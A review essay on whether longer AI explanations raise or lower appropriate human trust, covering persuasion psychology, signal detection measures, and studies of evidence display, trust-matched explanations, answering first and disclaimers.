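In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers. In Winikoff's, some full explanations made people less sure that a robot or a drone had acted correctly. Psychologists have studied several effects that could raise or lower trust in this way. Most of the original experiments are decades old and none involved an autonomous system, so applying their findings here takes some guesswork.

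### Length as a sign of quality

People who can't judge an argument may go by how much of it there is. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When the exam would not affect them, they agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were bad. When it would affect them, more arguments increased agreement if the arguments were good and reduced it if they were bad.

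According to Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, people who are willing and able to think an argument through respond to its merits. People who don't care about the topic, know little about it or are distracted rely more on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The theory therefore predicts that length will raise trust most among people who cannot check the content.

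Adding arguments also adds content, so a better test of length keeps the arguments the same. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) did this in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. First, 120 students listed what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview that gave three arguments against protecting it, either all strong or all weak. The arguments averaged about 160 words in the long version and 77 in the short one, with essentially the same information. The table shows how strongly students opposed protection afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 15. Before reading, the average was 2.2.

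| Facts and actions listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Some | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Many | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students who had listed little, the long versions were more persuasive by about 1.5 points, a significant difference. Length made almost no difference to students who had listed a lot, but strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones did.

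The students who knew little still noticed which arguments were weak. They rated the validity of the strong arguments at about 10.5 out of 15 and that of the weak ones at about 6.4, but the weak ones persuaded them at least as much. Noticing a flaw in an explanation may therefore not stop someone from accepting its conclusion.

The evidence that knowledge makes the difference is not strong. Each figure in the table comes from only 8 to 14 students, and the effect of length did not differ significantly between the three groups. An earlier experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) found almost the opposite of what the theory predicts. Six arguments were more persuasive than two only for people who expected to discuss the topic later. The number of arguments made no difference to the others, who were more persuaded when the writer was likeable.

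One possible reason is that likeability was the more noticeable cue. A chatbot's answer has no human author for readers to like or dislike, so its length and tone may influence them more.

### The feeling of understanding

People may also trust an explanation because it is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people were slightly more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text colour made them easy to read. This could explain why readable text is persuasive, but not why longer text would be. Raw reasoning traces are hard to follow, yet in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment they raised trust about as much as summaries did.

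A longer explanation could make people think they understand more than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They studied what people thought they already knew, so it is only a guess that reading several pages of reasoning creates the same illusion.

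Palod and colleagues collected data relevant to this guess. After judging each answer to an exam problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer.

| | Found it helpful | Accepted the answer: helpful | Accepted the answer: not helpful | Judged correctly: helpful | Judged correctly: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% | 35.6% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
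| Summary of trace | 64.0% | 77.3% | 25.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 59.7% | 50.9% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

Judging from the published figures, when people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

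For traces, then, a feeling of understanding was a poor indicator of accurate judgement. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion. The pattern also reversed for one-sided and two-sided explanations, where people judged more accurately when they found the text helpful.

### How extra reasons can lower trust

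Weak reasons can make a strong one less convincing. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions about a person when irrelevant facts were mixed with relevant ones. This makes sense if people average the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose a robot gives one reason with a strength of 0.9, then two more of 0.3 each. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.5, but the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

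Dilution could explain why Winikoff's full explanations did worse than contrastive ones, which left out goals such as wanting to make pancakes. It is less clear why the two longest explanations did not have this effect.

Stating the obvious may also make people suspicious. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people expect each other to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. He was unsure about the "no more" part, since extra information might only waste time, but added that listeners may assume the extra information has some point. Someone who hears a robot give an obvious reason for taking out a bowl may wonder what prompted it. If so, the same explanation should do harm when the listener already knows the reason, but not when the action is puzzling. Grice offered no experiment, and Winikoff did not vary how much people already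 knew.

A simpler possibility is that every extra statement gives people something else to disagree with. If each one has an independent chance $q$ of seeming wrong, the chance that at least one of $k$ statements seems wrong is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

When $q$, the chance that a given statement seems wrong to a reader, is 5%, the chance that the reader objects to at least one is 19% for four statements and 40% for ten. Springer and Whittaker's mood gauge coloured every word. Even if each colour had only a 1% chance of seeming wrong, 63% of people would object to at least one colour in a 100-word text.

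Extra statements can also make a real mistake harder to pick out. Suppose a wrong answer contains one mistake, which readers notice half the time, and each correct statement in any answer has a 5% chance of seeming wrong. Readers reject any answer in which something seems wrong. With four statements per answer, they reject 19% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones. With ten, they reject 40% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. The longer answers make readers more suspicious overall but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

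The results from Lim and colleagues only partly fit this. People most often chose the format that split a problem into smaller questions as the best for evaluating reasoning critically (16 of 50), and it also had the most false alarms. But direct answers had more false alarms than plain steps, even though they gave people less to object to.

Overload is a less likely cause in Winikoff's experiment, where the explanations were short and participants weren't rushed. It is more plausible when people read long reasoning traces or supervise a vehicle. But overload doesn't necessarily lower trust. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, people who can't keep up will rely on simple cues, including length.

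### The cost of checking

Most of these accounts concern people's impressions of an explanation, not whether they can use it to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes checking easier. Its main example is an AI that reports whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its route, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall.

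Fok and Weld tabulate 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results had been published.

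An accurate explanation can still be useless for checking an AI's answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic phrases, the reader has to read the rest to discover that the critic hated the film. But if the AI is asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states his birthplace, the reader can check the answer immediately.

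Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with an AI that chose an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. Some saw only its choice, others saw its route highlighted, and others got the route in words ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

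Highlighted routes made people accept fewer wrong answers in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the easy and medium ones. Written directions described the same routes but did no better than giving no explanation at any difficulty. They were much harder to check because people had to trace each step on the maze. They also did not make people more trusting, which counts against the idea that any long explanation is persuasive.

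In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefits of checking against the effort. In symbols, checking is worthwhile when

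$$p \times h \times G > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $h$ is the chance that checking will reveal this, $G$ is the gain from catching a mistake, and $C$ is the cost of checking in time and effort. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth at most 10 cents. At 1 cent per answer, it is worth a fifth of a cent, and most people would sensibly not bother.

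Extra length usually raises $C$, but it can also raise $h$. The Recommender's charts in the drone experiment raised $h$, whereas the age of a report in Wright and colleagues' experiment did not. Fok and Weld give a case where a longer explanation should be better. If an AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest route, drawing all three routes would show that the other two are longer, which drawing the shortest alone does not. Nobody seems to have tested this.

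Mazes are unusually easy to check, and the simulated AI's explanations always exposed its mistakes. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, which makes $h$ small however carefully someone reads. Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the explanation's format, not its length, so their results give stronger support to the idea that the effort of checking matters than to any claim about length.

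### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate being more trusting from being better informed. Suppose each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and the reader accepts it if that impression is strong enough. Right answers tend to make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, which is the d-prime of earlier sections, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. Bias is the reader's general readiness to accept. It comes from the same two shares as d-prime, the right answers accepted ($H$) and the wrong answers accepted ($F$), but averages their $z$ values instead of subtracting one from the other:

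$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A positive $b$ means that people lean towards accepting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) and other papers usually report a criterion $c$, calculated the same way but with the opposite sign.

For the reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment, $z(H)$ is 0.706 and $z(F)$ is 0.132, so bias is 0.42. The table lists each group's bias next to its sensitivity.

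| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias towards accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Traces and two-sided explanations seem to have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about the same amount, but only traces made people more willing to accept answers in general. If traces had changed only that willingness, acceptance would have risen to about 70% for wrong answers when it rose to 76% for right ones, but the actual figure for wrong answers was 55%. Palod and colleagues' description of traces as persuasive but not informative therefore looks too harsh.

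The differences could easily be due to chance, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. With traces, sensitivity was 0.38 higher (95% interval about −0.1 to 0.9) and bias was 0.24 higher (about 0 to 0.5). These intervals treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The data can't show whether traces or two-sided explanations are better.

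Bias reduced accuracy only slightly in this experiment. With a sensitivity of 0.57 and half the answers wrong, an unbiased reader would judge 61.3% of answers correctly, and the people who read traces judged 60.4% correctly. Urging them to be more sceptical would have gained them less than one percentage point, so they needed better evidence to improve much further.

How much bias is sensible depends on how often the system is right and what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for anyone checking AI-assisted work for errors. In the notation used here, the reader should reject an answer only when their impression of it is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one:

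$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a right answer}}{\text{cost of accepting a wrong one}}$$

Each cost is how much worse that mistake is than the correct decision. If the system is right half the time and both mistakes are equally bad, $\beta$ is 1 and the best bias is zero. If the system is instead right 95% of the time, $\beta$ is 19, so a reader with little ability to spot mistakes should accept almost everything. $\beta$ then falls back to 1 only if accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, in which readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the AI is less accurate.

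In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that an AI's advice can shift bias without measurably changing sensitivity. Their 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and most had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people without AI, those who saw its recommendation needed less evidence to decide the theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty.

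People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. The bias in this experiment is a readiness to say the theme is there, which is not quite the same as a readiness to agree with the AI. Benk and Miller did not vary the length of the explanation, so the experiment is better evidence for the distinction between bias and sensitivity than for any account of length.

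### Why the effect might go both ways

The effect of length may depend on whether people can already judge the answer, which could explain the opposite results. No experiment has tested this directly.

Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could not check the model's answers, so they may have treated a longer explanation as a sign of quality. Longer explanations raised trust in right and wrong answers equally, which increased bias but not sensitivity.

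Winikoff's participants could already see that the robot's actions made sense, so extra reasons could add little support. They could still dilute the main reason, state the obvious or introduce something to disagree with, and any of these could make people less ready to say that the action was correct. The experiment cannot show whether bias or sensitivity changed, because it included no wrong actions.

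Some of Palod and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis. People who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem did about as well with a summary (79.2% of judgements correct) or a one-sided explanation (76.9%) as with no explanation. They did worse with the two longest kinds of text, reasoning traces (63.6%) and two-sided explanations. People who could not solve the problem did better with traces (58.9%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). But the 63.6% could represent as few as 7 correct judgements out of 11.

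Other results fit the hypothesis less well. It predicts only that traces would make people who could not solve the problems more trusting, but the traces seem to have helped these people tell right answers from wrong ones. The traces may have contained useful evidence. When people found a trace unhelpful, the answer was wrong about 56% of the time, so a muddled trace may have been a sign of a wrong answer.

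The robot and language-model experiments also differed in more than whether people could check the answer. Winikoff's full explanations added new reasons, while Steyvers and colleagues mostly asked for more words. Winikoff's participants judged actions in a story, while participants in the Steyvers study estimated the probability that a factual answer was right. Any of these differences might explain the results instead.

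A proper test would use the same system and questions for everyone, and half the system's actions would be wrong. Only half the participants would get enough background to judge each action themselves. Within each half, some would read a short explanation, some the same reasons in more words, and some a longer list of reasons.

If the hypothesis is right, extra words should make people without the background accept more actions, whether right or wrong. Extra reasons should make people with the background accept fewer right actions. If extra words that add no reasons also had this effect on people with the background, dilution and disagreement could not be the cause, because both depend on added reasons.

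To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in sensitivity between two groups, the experiment would need roughly 570 judgements of right actions and 570 of wrong ones in each group, nearly six times as many as Palod and colleagues had. If each person judged 20 actions, each of the six groups would need about 57 people, or somewhat more to allow for differences between people.

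## What works better than a longer explanation?

A design that works better than a longer explanation would lead people to accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones. Researchers have found several ways to stop people from accepting wrong outputs, but most also make people reject some correct ones.

### Showing the evidence

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a model's explanations with the articles' own text as evidence for checking an AI's answers. Each of the 162 participants checked 15 AI answers about details in three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and a third group read a language model's explanation of the answer.

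| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| D-prime | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The first two rows and d-prime are estimates from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates. People who read explanations were the fastest and trusted the AI most, but they missed more than twice as many errors as people who had the article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and d-prime was almost the same in all three groups. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept answers but not much better or worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

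In a set of 100 answers with 30 wrong, people with explanations would miss about 18 errors and reject one right answer. People with the three paragraphs would miss 6 errors and reject 11 right answers. The paragraphs are a better choice if missing an error is much worse than rechecking a right answer. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people with explanations would judge the most answers correctly once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time.

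The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had asked that model to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants who believed that a second AI had checked an answer had good reason to accept it, and a model that had tried to check might have exposed more errors.

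When the answer was a list or a summary, people accepted it less often with the three paragraphs than with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs left out something they needed. People with the full article were also significantly more accurate on these answers than people with explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly on simple answers, such as a location.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a tutoring task. Written reasoning made people rely more on an AI's wrong suggestions, but highlighting the relevant text did not.

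Evidence helps only if people act on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text written by a language model. One interface gave ordinary source citations. The other split the text and its sources into separate claims, then marked claims in the text that the sources did not support and claims in the sources that the text had left out. Participants trusted the model less with the second interface, but they did not edit its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the participants were avoiding a tiring task under time pressure. The amount of editing is a crude measure, though, since changing one word can correct a false claim.

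An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked having explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the AI's advice.

### Explaining when trust is too low or too high

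People make different mistakes depending on how much they trust a system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied doctors whose first diagnosis differed from an AI's. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

The researchers therefore tried matching the explanation to the person's trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with three or four sentences supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

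In experiments with a simulated AI, supporting explanations reduced rejection of right answers by 13% to 31% when trust was low. Counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23% when trust was high. The sum of the two error rates also fell in both cases, so errors of the other kind did not cancel out the improvement. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

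The researchers then repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first.

| | Usual advice | Explanation matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
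| Final decision correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results are among the most encouraging in this area, but the explanations may themselves have changed people's trust. Because the comparison selects moments when trust was low or high, the low-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people or problems.

Extra time may also explain some of the benefit. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds when trust was low did not help.

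A real system would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of doing this from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own trust ratings, and none detected low or high trust well. A system could keep asking users to rate their trust, but outside an experiment people seldom learn the right answer after every decision, so their ratings might be less informative.

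High trust is sometimes justified, and people who trust a very accurate system would keep reading reasons to doubt it. Showing the system's confidence avoids this problem if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The rule for matching wording to confidence has the same requirement. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence levels led people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. People who were asked questions that prompted reflection still tended to follow wrong advice.

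People may also dislike getting explanations only some of the time. *Less or More* (2025) tested short explanations on smartwatches and found that people were less satisfied when structured explanations appeared only sometimes than when they always appeared.

### A short reason first, with more on request

Another option is progressive disclosure, showing a short explanation first and letting people ask for more. Springer and Whittaker recommended this after their experiments with the mood gauge. In their follow-up study of 12 students, half saw the coloured words as they typed, and half saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The interviews suggested that people start with a simple idea of how a system works and look more closely when something surprises them.

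One argument for starting simply was that it hides the system's possible errors while people form that idea. This may make a system more pleasant to use, but it is a poor reason if the aim is to help people catch errors. The study did not test whether either group judged the gauge more accurately.

The best evidence for showing detail in steps comes from *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, in which people wrote the best critiques of a property recommender when they got detailed information gradually. The study had only 32 participants across four groups, and they were asked to find faults, not to decide which recommendations to accept. *From Text to Trust* (2025) did measure such decisions, by having people use an AI's advice to predict others' incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change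 their accuracy or how often they followed right or wrong advice, whether the analysis appeared in sequence or all at once.

A short explanation can be as persuasive as a long one. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people had a relevant piece of information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If the same happens with progressive disclosure, people may make up their minds from the brief explanation before deciding whether to read more.

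Many people who can read more never do. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source, and few of the children in Kaptein's study tapped for an explanation often. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes six users of a tutoring system who never opened its explanations, some because the short hint seemed clear enough. Even when an explanation is on the screen, people may barely look at it. In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

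In a later study, Springer and Whittaker found that users were more likely to consult extra information while they were still working out how the system operated. That is a good time to explain the system's general weaknesses, but an explanation given then doesn't help someone notice a mistake months later.

Designers can push people to read explanations. The tutoring system in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) opened the first page of its explanation automatically and asked for confirmation if a student tried to close it within 27 seconds. This prompting may be reasonable in a lesson, but a drone operator would probably find it intolerable.

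The first layer matters most because it may be the only one people read. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an observation that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". *Better Together?* (2024) warns that dividing an explanation into levels is difficult and can hide essential information. It is probably safer to begin with what is most likely to expose a mistake, such as the sentence in the source that settles the question, than with a summary of the argument. None of these studies tested that choice.

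Layout can help people who want the full reasoning. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) turned reasoning traces into interactive charts with labelled and summarised steps. People understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort than when they read the raw text. However, the experiments on full traces suggest that understanding a trace better may not lead to better decisions about its answer.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

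People might examine advice more carefully if they have already thought about the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which required them to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

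| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People accepted wrong advice less often with the designs that prompted thinking, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Going by the figures, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with the other designs, so the improvement on wrong advice seems to have come with a decline on right advice.

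These results combine three designs that did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. People found the thinking designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those two differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on the whole task, including the replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among them and from 3% to 6% among the others. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient alone.

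Spillner and colleagues summarise two other tests. Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better decisions with an AI's help when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI about medical images, which is an improvement only when the AI is wrong.

Answering first may also make people stick to their own mistakes. In their student-dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues report that with each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer, they were 18% less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. People may have become attached to answers they had worked on, but they may also have had better reasons for them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not control how long anyone thought.

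### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three further ways of making people more careful on 400 participants. The participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answers before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good about as often as bad.

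One group saw the usual advice, which included an explanation. The second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had been less certain about when it wrote them. The fourth read advice that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions they had first answered differently.

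| | Usual advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer only implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| D-prime | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Answering first is not enough, since people still switched to wrong advice more than half the time (first column). Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced this, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio that Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance.

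That ratio is a flawed measure because it can rise just because people become more cautious. Someone with a d-prime of 0.5 might follow 69% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, for a ratio of 1.38. If they became more cautious and followed 50% and 31% instead, the ratio would rise to 1.61, but their d-prime, which measures how well they tell right advice from wrong, would stay the same. D-prime was also higher with the reminder, but with only two LSAT questions per person, the differences could easily be due to chance.

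Neither the reminder nor the other designs significantly improved the ratio in the jar task. When the model left out the last step of its calculation, fewer people moved their estimates towards bad advice (57%, down from 85%), but fewer also moved towards good advice (67%, down from 91%). People also took much longer, and some apparently thought that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

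Across all the LSAT conditions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. The reminder was the only condition in which confidence rose significantly less after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors and finds that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In another study, it helped them detect errors across three kinds of task. People can then focus their effort on the cases that need it, but only if the developers already know the system's weak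 points.

### When a full explanation is still useful

One could object to all these comparisons that explanations have purposes besides helping someone decide whether to accept an output. Springer and Whittaker list several, including helping users learn, letting designers check what a system is really doing, and meeting a possible legal right to an explanation.

These purposes can justify much more detail. An investigator studying a drone crash may have weeks to examine every reason for its last turn, including those that would have distracted the operator. Someone challenging a refused loan may need to see all the facts the system used to find the one that is incorrect. A contrastive explanation could leave out that fact if the software guessed wrong about which alternative the person had in mind.

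Explanations matched to trust are especially unsuitable for people who want to challenge a decision. Someone who doubted the decision would need the reasons against it but would get more arguments in its favour. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that selective transparency does not suit every setting, and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

Giving people more text does not necessarily make them responsible for catching mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have also punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had made up. In both cases, the organisation or professional was responsible for checking the output. A detailed record could help them check it, even if it would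 not help a customer during a chat.

A record for investigators should include the system's inputs, the sources it retrieved and the actions it took, as well as the language model's reasoning trace, because the trace can leave out something that determined the answer. Operators and customers do not have to see all of this when they make a decision, as long as someone can get it later.

Researchers need to test separately whether a detailed record helps people find and correct faults. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes an ongoing study that compares ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace that links each conclusion to the assumptions behind it. The researchers plan to measure whether people can trace those links and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice and reject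 right advice. They have not yet reported results.
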